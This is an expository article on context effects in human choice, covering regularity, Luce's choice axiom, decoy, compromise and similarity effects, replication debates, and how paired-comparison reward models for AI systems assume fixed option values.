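# Context-dependent valuation: how the available alternatives change what an option seems worth, and what this means for learning preferences

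## Choice sets, attributes and the idea of a fixed utility function

Context-dependent valuation is people's tendency to judge the same option as better or worse depending on what they compare it with. A shopper may prefer camera A to camera B when the shop stocks only those two, but prefer B to A when it also stocks a third. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have collected evidence of such shifts for several decades, but the standard theory of choice does not allow for them. The shifts matter to anyone who tries to infer what people want from what they choose, including engineers who train AI systems on human judgements.

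In an example from Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), a buyer is choosing between two personal computers, one with 960K of memory for $1,200 and one with 640K for $1,000. The two computers form the choice set, meaning the options a person can choose among on one occasion. Memory and price are attributes, the qualities on which the options differ. *Multi-Attribute Decision by Sampling* (Ronayne and Brown, 2016) similarly treats hotels as points on a plane, with price along one axis and rating along the other. A hotel that is both cheaper and better rated than another dominates it, which makes the choice easy. Neither computer dominates the other, so the buyer has to decide whether an extra 320K of memory is worth $200.

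A utility function assigns each option a number for how much the person wants it, taking all its attributes together. The simplest one for this buyer multiplies the memory by what each K is worth to them and subtracts the price. It leaves out the value of owning a computer at all, which is the same for both machines. Someone who values memory at 70 cents per K gets 672 − 1,200 = −528 for the larger machine and 448 − 1,000 = −552 for the smaller, and buys the larger. At 50 cents per K the figures are −720 and −680, so they buy the smaller. Each machine's utility depends only on its own memory and price and how much the buyer values memory, not on which other computers are in the shop.

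### Value maximisation and its first consequence

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, describe the standard theory, value maximisation, in which each option has a real number as its value and a person chooses the available option with the highest value. This theory underlies the classical economic theory of the consumer. It allows any values, however eccentric, provided they stay the same whatever else is on offer.

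The assumption has a consequence that an observer can check without knowing the values. If a person picks x from a large choice set, then, ignoring ties, x has the highest value in the set. It still has the highest value after some of the other options are removed, so the person must still pick x. A joke attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser describes a diner who violates this condition. Offered apple or blueberry pie, the diner orders apple, learns from the waiter that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Someone who picks blueberry from all three pies should also pick it when cherry is unavailable, but this diner picked apple.

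For a finite collection of options, the condition is also sufficient. If a person picks exactly one option from every possible choice set and never violates the condition, an observer can rank the options by putting the person's choice from the full collection first, their choice from the remaining options second, and so on. The person will then pick the highest-ranked member of any smaller set, because they already chose it from a set containing all the others. Fixed values and consistency under removal are therefore equivalent, at least for a person who always makes the same choice from the same set.

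### Choice probabilities and regularity

People's choices vary between occasions and from person to person, so choice data are usually recorded as shares, such as 40 of 100 buyers choosing the larger machine. P(x|S) denotes the probability that someone who faces the choice set S picks x. The usual way to reconcile such probabilities with value maximisation is a random utility model, in which the values of the options vary randomly between people or occasions and each person chooses the option with the highest value at the time. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) describes these as the workhorse models, used explicitly or implicitly, in fields including recommender systems, search ranking, marketing and the analysis of auctions.

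The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned the idea into a practical statistical method, explained it plainly in ACCESS Magazine. Tastes vary across the population, and the attributes of the options determine the tipping point in that range of tastes where people switch from one option to another. For the two computers, the tipping point is 62.5 cents per K. If 40% of buyers value memory more highly than that, the machine with more memory gets 40% of the sales. Cutting its price to $1,100 lowers the tipping point to 31.25 cents, so buyers whose valuations lie between the two figures now choose it too. The shares change smoothly with price, even though each buyer chooses one machine or the other.

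Now put a third computer, z, on the shelf. A buyer with fixed values either still likes their earlier choice best or likes z better. Nobody has a reason to move from the smaller of the original machines to the larger one, since nothing in the comparison between those two has changed. The newcomer can take buyers from the others but cannot send them any. This gives the condition called regularity:

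P(x | S with z added) ≤ P(x | S)

Regularity means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. Simonson and Tversky stress that if every individual maximises value, regularity holds in the data for the whole group, so a violation shows that not everyone is maximising value. This is true for any spread of tastes, including one person's tastes as they shift from day to day. However, the people who face the larger set must have the same spread of tastes as those who face the smaller one, which is why an experimenter would assign participants to the two sets at random.

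### Luce's axiom

In a book of 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a much stronger condition. Each option has a positive number v(x), and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total:

P(x|S) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over all y in S)

When the probability of x is divided by that of y, the totals cancel and leave v(x)/v(y), so the odds between two options are the same in every choice set that contains both. This is the form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) that matters for choice data. Seshadri and colleagues give a case with three options chosen 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Under IIA, those figures also determine the probabilities for every pair. The most popular option would be chosen over either of the others 8 times in 9, and the other two would be chosen equally often when paired with each other. Without IIA, an analyst can infer very little about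 the pairs from the three figures.

Luce's v differs slightly from the computer buyer's utility, because the option with the highest v is chosen most often rather than always. If u(x) = ln v(x), Luce's formula becomes the multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing x is exp(u(x)) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the available options. A random utility model gives the same probabilities if each option's value is u(x) plus an independent random disturbance drawn from the Gumbel (or double exponential) distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape. In this sense, Luce's rule is one random utility model among many. It satisfies regularity because a new option increases the total without changing v(x), so it cannot make x more likely to be chosen.

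Analysts accept an assumption as strong as IIA because it greatly reduces the data they need. Seshadri and colleagues count n − 1 free parameters for a model of n options that satisfies IIA, and (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for a model that lets every option have a different value in every choice set. For ten options, that is 9 parameters against 4,097. Few data sets could support estimating the larger number. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that actual data typically don't contain all the possible choice sets, or even all the possible pairs. IIA lets analysts use the observed choice sets to predict choices in the missing ones, but those predictions may be badly wrong if IIA is false.

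### Paired comparisons and reward models

When the choice set has only two members, Luce's rule reduces to

P(x over y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons. The odds depend only on the difference between two fixed scores. A difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Odds also multiply across pairs, so if x beats y by 3 to 1 and y beats z by 2 to 1, x must beat z by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Paired data can therefore refute the model, for instance by showing that x and z beat each other equally often.

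However, choices between two options do not show how adding a third would change the odds. Seshadri and colleagues prove a related result for their own model, in which each option can raise or lower the value of every other option in the set. If all the observed choices come from sets of the same size, such as pairs, they cannot determine the model's parameters, because several different patterns of influence fit the data equally well.

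Paired comparisons are nevertheless the usual data for training a reward model, which gives each output of an AI system a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who focus on recovering people's objectives from data, with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and work out how to achieve it. Developers who fit a reward model are doing the economists' task as part of an engineering project. They collect many thousands of examples, each with a prompt, two outputs and a judge's verdict on which is better. A neural network takes the prompt and one output and returns a score, then does the same for the other output. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a predicted probability for the verdict, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, a procedure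 called maximum likelihood. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, for example, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first output is 73%. If the judge did prefer it, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and the network changes little; if the judge preferred the other, the penalty is about 1.31, and the network changes more. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Developers then use the finished scores to train the AI system or to select among its outputs. This standard design assumes that each output has a fixed value, because the network scores it without taking the alternative into account, but real annotation data do not always fit that assumption.

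### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection to Luce's axiom in his 1960 review of Luce's book. His example was a choice among a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under another conductor. Most people now learn a version about commuting.

Suppose 100 commuters can drive or take a red bus, and 50 choose each. In Luce's formula, the car and the red bus then have equal values, say 1 each. The bus company adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. Commuters offered only the two buses would split evenly between them, so the blue bus also has a value of 1. When all three options are available, the formula predicts that a third of the commuters will choose each. The number of drivers would therefore fall from 50 to about 33, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color.

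A more believable explanation is that each commuter has a fixed ranking. Fifty prefer driving to either bus. The other fifty prefer either bus to driving, but twenty-five of them like the red bus best and twenty-five the blue. When only the red bus runs, all fifty bus riders take it. When the blue bus is added, twenty-five of them switch to the blue one, and the drivers keep driving.

| Situation | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
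|---|---|---|---|
| Car and red bus only | 50 | 50 | not offered |
| Blue bus added, by Luce's formula | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Blue bus added, with the fixed rankings above | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Blue bus added, a pattern no fixed rankings can produce | 40 | 55 | 5 |

With the fixed rankings, the odds of car against red bus are 1 to 1 before the blue bus is introduced and 2 to 1 afterwards. IIA fails for the group, although no commuter has changed their mind. The blue bus took all its passengers from the red bus because people who like one bus tend to like the other. The same arithmetic applies to a single commuter who is in the mood to drive on 50 of 100 mornings. Simonson and Tversky acknowledge in a footnote that differences in taste can shift the relative shares of two options even when everybody maximises value.

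Ronayne and Brown define a context effect as a change in the relative frequency of choosing one option over another when the rest of the choice set changes. They note that, under classical utility theory, adding seemingly irrelevant options does not affect choice. This invariance holds for a single person with one fixed ranking. But if we applied the definition literally to group shares, we would count the commuters as showing a context effect, when their choices show only that people differ.

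In the last line of the table, however, the red bus goes from 50 passengers to 55. At most 50 of those people would have taken it before, so at least five would have driven when the only options were the car and the red bus, but now take the red bus even though the car is still available. Someone with a fixed ranking that puts the car above the red bus would not make that switch, so differences between people's rankings cannot explain the total. This violates regularity. Experimenters have produced such increases, most famously by adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the two existing options but not the other (the attraction effect).

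Regularity can hold even when people's preferences change. If adding z leads ten buyers to switch from x to y and ten others to switch from y to x, the shares don't change and regularity holds, although twenty people have reversed their preferences. To detect these reversals, a researcher has to observe the same person's choices from more than one set. A violation of regularity also doesn't establish that anybody has made a mistake, since a new option may give the buyer information about the old ones.

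### What counts as context

Researchers use the word "context" for at least three things. Simonson and Tversky use it for the set of alternatives under consideration, and note that other writers include further features of the choice environment. They distinguish the local context, the options on offer now, from the background context, the options the person has met earlier. The formal model in *Context-Dependent Preferences* has a separate component for each.

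The third computer on the shelf is an example of local context, the options available at the moment of choice. To study background context, the options people have seen earlier, Simonson and Tversky had participants begin with several choices between computers that differed in memory and price. Extra memory in these early pairs cost $4 per K for half of the participants and 50 cents per K for the other half. Everyone then chose from the same target pairs, in which extra memory cost $2 per K. Of those who had seen expensive memory, 52% chose the machine with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen cheap memory.

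"Context" can also mean the situation in which somebody chooses or the question they are asked, either of which can change while the options stay the same. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* cites earlier findings that people's preferences between gambles differ according to whether they evaluate them as a potential buyer or seller, and that the appeal of a small reward relative to a larger one depends on whether the rewards arrive soon or in the distant future.

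Context-dependent valuation here covers the effects of the options on offer, the options met earlier, and the salience of attributes. Salience is how strongly an attribute draws attention in a comparison, and so how much it counts. It is included because it can also depend on the alternatives. A price of $1,200 may stand out when every other machine on the shelf costs half as much, and go almost unnoticed among machines at $1,150 and $1,250. Roles, dates and the wording of questions matter here only where they change which options or attributes a person compares.

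## How a third option changes the choice between two others

Psychologists and marketing researchers have described three ways a third option can shift people's choices between two others: the similarity, attraction and compromise effects. They differ in where the third option lies relative to the original pair. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) offered students two six-packs of beer, one at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 out of 100 and the other at $2.60 with a rating of 70. Neither beer dominates, because one is cheaper and the other is better, and each extra point of quality costs 4 cents. The table lists three possible third beers. The one at $1.80 with a rating of 40 comes from the experiment, while the other two are invented examples that lie on the straight line through the original pair when price is plotted against quality.

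| Third beer | Position | Effect on the $1.80 beer rated 50 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.88, rated 52 | Close to it and about equally good | Loses more share than the $2.60 beer does (similarity effect) |
| $1.80, rated 40 | Close to it and clearly worse | Gains share (attraction effect) |
| $1.00, rated 30 | Further along the line, making it the middle option | Gains relative to the $2.60 beer (compromise effect) |

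In the second row, the newcomer costs the same as the cheaper original beer and is ten points worse, so the cheaper beer dominates it. The $2.60 beer doesn't dominate the newcomer, because it costs 80 cents more. This is why many researchers call the attraction effect "asymmetric dominance". All three effects also occur outside shopping. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) found them within a single perceptual task.

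A researcher can measure the effects by comparing choices from the pair with choices from all three options, which tests regularity directly. Ronayne and Brown instead define them by comparing two sets of three, with the extra option near A in one and near B in the other. The difference is then usually larger, because the extra option pushes the shares in opposite directions, but the comparison doesn't include choices from the pair alone. It can still reveal a failure of regularity, if A's share of one larger set and B's share of the other add up to more than 100%. Under regularity, neither share can exceed the same option's share of the pair, and the two shares of the pair add up to 100%.

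### Similar options of equal value

The $1.88 beer has the same role as the blue bus. It appeals to people who would rather save money than drink a better beer. They already buy the $1.80 beer, so the new one takes its customers mainly from that beer. As with the buses, IIA fails and regularity holds, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the original two beers they prefer.

In 1972, Amos Tversky proposed an explanation he called elimination by aspects. In his description, quoted by Kohli and Jedidi, a person treats each option as a set of aspects, selects one aspect with a probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. Suppose that 90 of 200 commuters drive and 110 take the red bus. When a blue bus is added, a commuter still chooses first between car and bus, with the same probabilities as before, and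 only then chooses a color. Now 90 commuters drive and 55 take each bus, so the car moves from second place to first. Kohli and Jedidi point out that the theory therefore violates even a weak form of IIA, in which other options may change the odds between two options but not which of them is more popular. It does satisfy regularity.

According to *The quirks of human decisions*, an article on the teaching website Exploring Economics, Tversky tested the theory by asking participants to judge numbers of dots, choose between gambles, and pick the best college applicant on several criteria. Elimination by aspects gave the best predictions for the gambles and the applicants, but a standard rational model did better for the dots, where only one quantity mattered. Huber and colleagues cite other early experiments that found the similarity effect both in individuals' choice probabilities and in the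 share of a group choosing each option. Even in one person's repeated choices, though, ordinary variation in mood could produce the effect.

### An option that almost nobody chooses

Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. Its failure would matter to economists as well as psychologists. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers note in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006) that most economists define rationality by consistency principles of this kind.

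Huber and colleagues suggested why earlier tests had found no failures. A new option can take customers from an existing one (substitution), and it can change how people see the existing options (distortion). In earlier tests the new option was usually good enough to take a substantial share, so substitution could hide any distortion. A dominated decoy takes almost no customers, which leaves the distortion visible. This is why adding a similar option lowers an existing option's share when the two are equally good but can raise it when the new one is clearly worse.

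Their participants were 153 business students, who chose between options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. The researchers divided the students into four groups and varied which option was the target and where they put the decoy. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The average gain was 16 points for television sets but only 2 for lotteries. These gains violate regularity, and therefore IIA as well.

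However, the shares without a decoy evidently come from a second session two weeks later, since the four groups account for nearly all of the 153 students. Many of the same students chose again in that session, which complicates the comparison. The session also provides a rarer kind of evidence, the same person's choices from two different sets. Ninety-three students repeated the task without the decoys, giving 552 pairs of choices. In 69 pairs the student chose the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was absent, and in 40 the student did the opposite. Some people change their answers after two weeks regardless of the options. If that explains the 40 reversals in the opposite direction and a similar number in the expected one, about 29 are left to attribute to the decoy, or 5% of the pairs. The target's overall share was only 56% with the decoy, compared with 53%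 without it, partly because a few students picked the decoy itself. Huber and colleagues thought that students had repeated their earlier answers, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

The decoy's effect depended on its position but not on how bad it was. For the cheaper beer, the two most effective positions are illustrated by decoys at the same price with ratings of 40 and 30. Each position raised the target's share by an average of 13 points across the products. The researchers had expected the worse decoy to have more influence because it widened the range of quality more and might have made the competitor's 20-point advantage seem smaller. Decoys priced between the two beers had less effect. For example, the position illustrated by a $2.20 decoy with the target's rating of 50 added only 4 points on average, which was not statistically significant.

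### Reasons for choosing

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences look for the option supported by the best reasons. Someone who doesn't know whether price or quality matters more can still say that the target beats the decoy, because that is true however the two attributes are weighted. To test this, he gave 372 marketing students choices that included one between two beers and one between two cars. Some students saw only the pair, some saw it with a decoy for one option, and others saw it with a decoy for the other.

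| Option | Share in the pair | With a decoy it dominates | With a decoy its rival dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer at $1.90, quality 65 | 31% | 43% | 19% |
| Beer at $2.80, quality 75 | 69% | 77% | 55% |
| Car with ride quality 83, 24 miles per gallon | 39% | 62% | 23% |
| Car with ride quality 73, 33 miles per gallon | 61% | 76% | 33% |

Every option gained share when it dominated a decoy, which violates regularity in each case. The shares the two beers received as targets add up to 120%, and those of the two cars add up to 138%, but regularity allows at most 100%. Because the comparison is between groups of students, it can't show which students would have chosen differently from another set.

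Simonson promised half of the students confidentiality and told the others that their choices would be listed by name for the class to evaluate, and that they might be asked to justify them. The attraction effect was 17 points stronger on average among the students who expected to be evaluated. He also asked 23 graduate students to think aloud as they chose. One of them had earlier rated the importance of a supermarket's distance as 10 out of 10 and its variety as 4. This student first chose the nearest store, but switched to the one with the most variety after noticing that it was both closer and better stocked than a third store. The student abandoned the nearest store while thinking about a comparison between the other two. All the students in this study saw the same sets, so it doesn't show what they would have chosen without the decoy.

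### The middle option

Simonson used the same idea to predict a new effect. If people find a middle option easy to defend, an option should do better when a third one puts it in the middle, even if it dominates neither of the others. This is the opposite of the similarity effect, which would have the new option take more customers from the middle option because the two are usually closer to each other.

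One test used a television at $350 with a picture rating of 85 and another at $299 with a rating of 80. As before, different students saw each range of options. When the range also included a $503 television rated 100, 51% of students chose the $350 television and 23% chose the $299 one. When it instead included a $146 television rated 65, 43% chose the $350 one and 48% chose the $299 one. The odds between the two changed from more than 2 to 1 to slightly below even, which violates IIA. The results are barely consistent with regularity, because the highest shares for the two televisions, 51% and 48%, add up to 99%, just under the limit of 100%. Across all the products, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle. Expecting an audience made little difference to the compromise effect in this experiment, although it had strengthened the effect in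 an earlier pilot.

His test with calculator batteries removed substitution by making the third option unavailable. Students could choose a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion, or one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. When only these two were described, 57% took the 12-hour battery. This rose to 66% when the page also described an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, and fell to 40% when the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours and had a 6% risk. All three groups had the same two batteries to choose from, so if the batteries' values were fixed, the split should have been the same apart from chance. Strictly speaking, the choice set never changed, so regularity doesn't apply. IIA fails if an option that people can see but not choose counts as present. Simonson and Tversky later tried the same thing with dominated options and found no consistent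 pattern. An unavailable option sometimes raised the share of the one it would have dominated, perhaps because people took "out of stock" as a sign of popularity.

### Tradeoff contrast

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky tried to explain these findings with two principles. They tested the principles in 22 experiments, each with between 100 and 220 participants, and all the tests compared different groups of people. The first principle, tradeoff contrast, is that people judge the rate at which they trade one attribute for another by comparing it with other rates they encounter. Paying $2 for a unit of quality looks better when the alternative is paying $4 than when it is paying 50 cents.

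Their microwave experiment is an example. Participants first looked at pictures and descriptions of five ovens from a store catalog. Sixty of them then chose between a small Emerson and a medium-sized Panasonic, each at 35% off, and another sixty chose from these two and a larger Panasonic at only 10% off. With the discounts, the Emerson cost about $71, the medium Panasonic $117 and the large one $180. The three ovens were 0.3 cubic feet apart in size, so the first step up cost about $46 and the second $63. The larger Panasonic made the medium one look like a bargain:

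| Oven | Two ovens offered | Three ovens offered |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson, 0.5 cubic feet | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic, 0.8 cubic feet | 43% | 60% |
| Panasonic, 1.1 cubic feet | not offered | 13% |

The medium Panasonic's rise from 43% to 60% violates regularity. Everyone had already seen all the products, so the second group learned nothing about the market from the larger Panasonic that the first group didn't know. The statistical evidence is modest, though. The result passed the usual significance threshold on a one-sided test but would narrowly miss it on a two-sided one, and later attempts to repeat experiments of this kind have often failed.

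A test with gasoline isolates the principle better because no option was clearly inferior. One group chose among 87 octane at $1.01 a gallon, 90 octane at $1.08 and 93 octane at $1.21, so the first step up cost 7 cents and the second 13 cents. Among those who chose 87 or 90 octane, about 70% took the 90, compared with 61% when only those two were available. For other groups, 90 octane cost $1.14, making the first step 13 cents and the second 7 cents. The share taking 90 octane over 87 was then 42% when only those two were available and about 32% when 93 octane was included. Simonson and Tversky call the gain enhancement and the loss detraction. Tradeoff contrast predicts both, whereas a general liking for middle options would explain only the gain and the similarity effect only the loss. The shares moved in the predicted direction in this test and in a similar one with computers, though not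 every change was significant. The experiments showed changes in the odds of choosing one original option over the other, but no significant violation of regularity.

Another experiment addressed the objection that people use the comparison only because they can't judge the products. Participants handled samples of paper towels and facial tissues, then chose one item to take from a good towel, a good tissue and a poor third item. When the third item was a poor towel, 63% chose the good towel and 28% the good tissue. When it was a poor tissue, the shares were 52% and 42%. Under regularity, the highest shares for the two good items, 63% and 42%, should total no more than 100%. They total 105%, but an excess of 5 points could easily be chance in groups of this size. When the researchers offered $6 in cash or an elegant Cross pen, 36% chose the pen, and 46% did when an unattractive second pen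 was also available. One in ten participants received what they chose. The increase in the pen's share would also violate regularity, but the evidence is again weak, significant only at the 10% level.

Simonson and Tversky also mention that the retailer Williams-Sonoma sold a bread maker for $275 and then added a slightly larger one at $429. Few people bought the new machine, but sales of the old one almost doubled. There was no comparison group, so a general increase in demand for bread makers could also explain the rise.

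### Extremeness aversion

The second principle, extremeness aversion, extends loss aversion, the finding that people give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size. Simonson and Tversky suggested that people also give more weight to an option's disadvantages relative to the other options than to its equal advantages. For example, suppose a disadvantage counts twice as much as an equal advantage, and each step up in a range of three cameras adds one unit of quality and one unit of price. Each camera then scores 1 − 2 = −1 against a neighbor, and the two extreme cameras score 2 − 4 = −2 against each other. Adding up each camera's two comparisons gives the middle one −2 and the others −3. If there were only two neighboring cameras, they would tie at −1.

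In the test, 106 participants chose between two real Minolta cameras, priced at $169.99 and $239.99, and split evenly. When another 115 people could also choose a $469.99 model, 22% took the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those who chose one of the two original cameras, 72% took the middle one, compared with 50% in the first group. A second experiment, in which everyone examined five cameras before choosing, gave the same pattern.

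The odds between the two cameras changed, so IIA fails. If differences in taste explained this, as they do with the buses, the new camera should have drawn its buyers mainly from the $239.99 model, which it more closely resembles. Simonson and Tversky call this prediction the betweenness inequality and derive it from value maximisation under conditions they consider very plausible. Instead, the cheapest camera lost 28 percentage points and the middle one lost none. The rise in the middle camera's share from 50% to 57% is too small in groups of this size to establish a failure of regularity.

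People sometimes avoid one extreme but not the other. Given a $39.99 Emerson cassette player and a top Sony at $149.99, 51% of participants chose the Emerson and 49% the Sony. When a $64.99 Sony was also available, 9% chose the Emerson, 48% the new Sony and 43% the top Sony. Simonson and Tversky call this polarization. They speculate that quality is the purpose of a purchase and price only a means to it, so the lowest quality of three seems worse than the highest price. This result violates IIA but not regularity. In further tests with dental insurance, binoculars and computers, regularity failed in five of seven comparisons. For example, the share choosing a pair of binoculars with 17-times magnification rose from 55% to 71% when a lower-priced 12-times pair became available.

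### Options seen earlier

Tradeoff contrast also applies to options that are no longer available. In the computer experiment described above, people who had seen expensive memory were more willing to pay for it later. Simonson and Tversky repeated the design with gifts of cash and coupons, each of which could be exchanged at a local store for an ordinary book or compact disc. One participant, drawn at random, would receive the gift they had chosen. In the first three choices, each extra coupon cost half of the participants $5 in cash and the other half $15. Everyone then chose between the same pairs of gifts, such as $77 and two coupons or $67 and three, where an extra coupon cost $10. The gift with more cash was chosen by 73% of those who had seen coupons at $5 and 47% of those who had seen them at $15.

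A single earlier choice was enough to change which option people preferred. After choosing between two computers where extra memory was expensive, 62% of participants chose the one with more memory from a new pair, compared with 32% when extra memory had been cheap. Participants tended to choose the machine furthest from those they had just seen. This is evidence against one explanation of the attraction effect, that people prefer whichever part of the range contains the most options.

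All these experiments gave both groups the same final choice set, so they don't test IIA or regularity. Their results contradict the assumption that an option's value doesn't depend on the options a person encountered earlier. The evidence is again a difference between groups, since nobody made the final choice under both conditions.

The computer buyers could defend their behavior. Someone who has seen memory at $4 per K can reasonably conclude that $2 is a good price, and someone who has seen it at 50 cents can conclude that the shop is overcharging and better offers exist elsewhere. The gift choices are harder to defend, because participants knew what cash was worth and could judge how much they wanted a book or a disc. If a person is barely willing to give up $10 for a coupon, seeing other gifts in which a coupon trades for $5 or $15 gives them no obvious reason to change their mind.

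## How large and how general these effects are

Almost every experiment described above gave people numbers to compare, such as a quality rating of 50 or a 2% risk of corrosion. Outside the laboratory, people more often look at a screen, taste a sample or remember a film. Frederick, Lee and Baskin ran 19 studies with options of this kind and found no attraction effect in any of them (*The Limits of Attraction*, 2014). Psychologists and marketing researchers have argued ever since about how general the effect is.

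### Pictures, tastes and numbers

The 19 studies had between 68 and 681 participants each. They used the usual comparison of choices with and without a decoy, but at least one attribute was something people could see, taste or recognize. Participants chose between hotel rooms using photographs and prices, between the films *Speed* and *Grease* with or without *Grease 2*, and between cherry and grape Kool-Aid with or without a watery grape. The decoy lowered the target's share about as often as it raised it. When the watery grape was available, the share choosing regular grape fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Frederick and colleagues call such a loss a repulsion effect.

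In another experiment, participants chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, and the decoy was a gamble slightly worse than the risky one. All participants had the same options, but some read the chance of winning as a percentage, while others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel.

| Safe and risky gambles | Format | Risky gamble's share without a decoy | With a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% chance of $197, 28% chance of $516 | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
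| The same | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 73% chance of $12, 28% chance of $33 | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| The same | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy produced clear violations of regularity when the chances were given as percentages, but had almost no effect when they were shown on a wheel. Misreading the wheel can't explain this, because participants in a follow-up with nearly the same wheels estimated the chances at 71% and 28% on average, very close to the true figures. The table also shows that the formats gave almost the same shares when a decoy was present and differed in how many people took the risky gamble without one. Saying that percentages made the risky gamble look poor until a decoy appeared is therefore as accurate as saying that the wheel blocked the decoy's effect.

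The result was similar for television sets. A decoy raised the share of participants choosing a $350 set from 33% to 57% when they read a numerical rating of its picture quality, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when they saw a sample image. The fall was again just short of statistical significance. When the researchers put the question to about 4,000 web users, only the rise with numerical ratings recurred.

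Several well-known results also failed to replicate. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004) offered MBA students a web subscription or a combined print and web subscription, and 43% chose the combination. When the list also included print alone at the same price as the combination, 72% did. Only 59 students took part. Among 256 picnickers who saw the same materials, 26% chose the combination without the print-only option and 23% with it. In the closest replication of Simonson and Tversky's choice between $6 and a Cross pen, adding a cheap pen lowered the Cross pen's share from 33% to 30% instead of raising it, though all the choices were hypothetical this time.

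Across all their studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five that used only numbers, and in none of the 27 where people could experience an attribute directly or judge it from a picture or description. Yang and Lynn (2014), in a paper published alongside theirs, reported 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts. Those are more than chance would normally produce, but far fewer than one would expect if the attraction effect were a general law of choice.

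### What a decoy needs in order to work

Huber, Payne and Puto, who had discovered the effect, replied the same year that it has boundary conditions. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) lists the obstacles they named. People may already strongly prefer one of the original options, may not notice that the target dominates the decoy, may weigh the attributes very differently from one another, or may strongly like or dislike the decoy.

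These obstacles could account for many of the 19 null results. Someone who hates grape flavoring will choose cherry whatever the other options are. One of the fruit decoys was a moldy apple, which could have put people off apples. The reply explains the probability wheel result less well, because the same gambles produced a large effect when the chances were given as percentages. Few people chose the decoy in either format, so most evidently noticed that it was worse.

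Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) directly tested the reply by asking people to choose among films based on their titles. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, their experiment met all of Huber and colleagues' conditions, and the effect was precisely zero. If those conditions fully explained when decoys work, the effect should have appeared.

The same paper suggests that the list is missing a condition, which is that the decoy must be worse overall than the target but not worse overall than the competitor. Suppose people have to pick the rectangle with the largest area. One is 10 units wide and 5 high, and the other is 5 wide and 10 high. A rectangle 10 wide and 4 high looks like a standard decoy for the first, because it is equally wide but less high, and it is still wider than the second. But its area is 40 and the others' areas are both 50, so anyone who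 judges area will see it as worse than both. A bad sequel probably has the same defect, since most people who rank *Grease 2* below *Grease* would also rank it below *Speed*.

To test the idea, the researchers designed star-like shapes that gave the target a clear advantage over the decoy and the competitor a much smaller one. These stars produced an attraction effect when arranged in a triangle, a layout in which Spektor and colleagues had earlier found repulsion with rectangles. This time, rectangles in a triangle produced no overall effect in either direction. The attraction effect may well require this difference in advantage, but that would make it less general. People tend to judge a film or a drink by a single overall impression, so a decoy that seems worse than the target will usually seem worse than the competitor too.

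Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, argue that the attraction effect depends on whether attributes are quantitative or qualitative, not on whether they are shown as numbers or pictures. Bars differ in length, for example, which is a quantity, while grape and cherry differ in kind. This distinction would explain why researchers have reported attraction effects in hummingbirds, honeybees and monkeys, which can't read numerals. It doesn't explain the probability wheel result, because a shaded area is also a quantity.

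### Changing the display

The largest test of these ideas is *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A journal accepted the study's design before the researchers collected the data. They recruited 2,293 people online, of whom 1,996 chose from sets of three. Each made 12 choices among apartments, cars, laptops, walking shoes, highlighters and paper towels, half from tables of numbers and half from bar charts. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether the layout made it easier to compare one attribute across options or to take in each option as a whole, which gave 24 conditions.

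Participants significantly favored the target over the competitor in 23 of the 24 conditions, often by about 60% to 40%. In the remaining condition the split was 54% to 46%, which fell short of the strict significance threshold the researchers had set to allow for running 24 tests. No condition produced repulsion. The effect was weaker with bar charts than with numbers but still present, so it does not depend on numerals. However, bar charts still show exact quantities, so these results don't overturn the null findings for photographs and tastes.

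The effect depended consistently on the order of the options. It was strongest when people saw the decoy first, then the target, then the competitor, and weakest when the competitor was between the other two. Evans and colleagues had found a more extreme version of this pattern when they reanalyzed earlier choices between rectangles. Three of the six possible orders gave strong attraction, and the two with the competitor in the middle gave strong repulsion. An average close to zero can therefore result from large effects in opposite directions.

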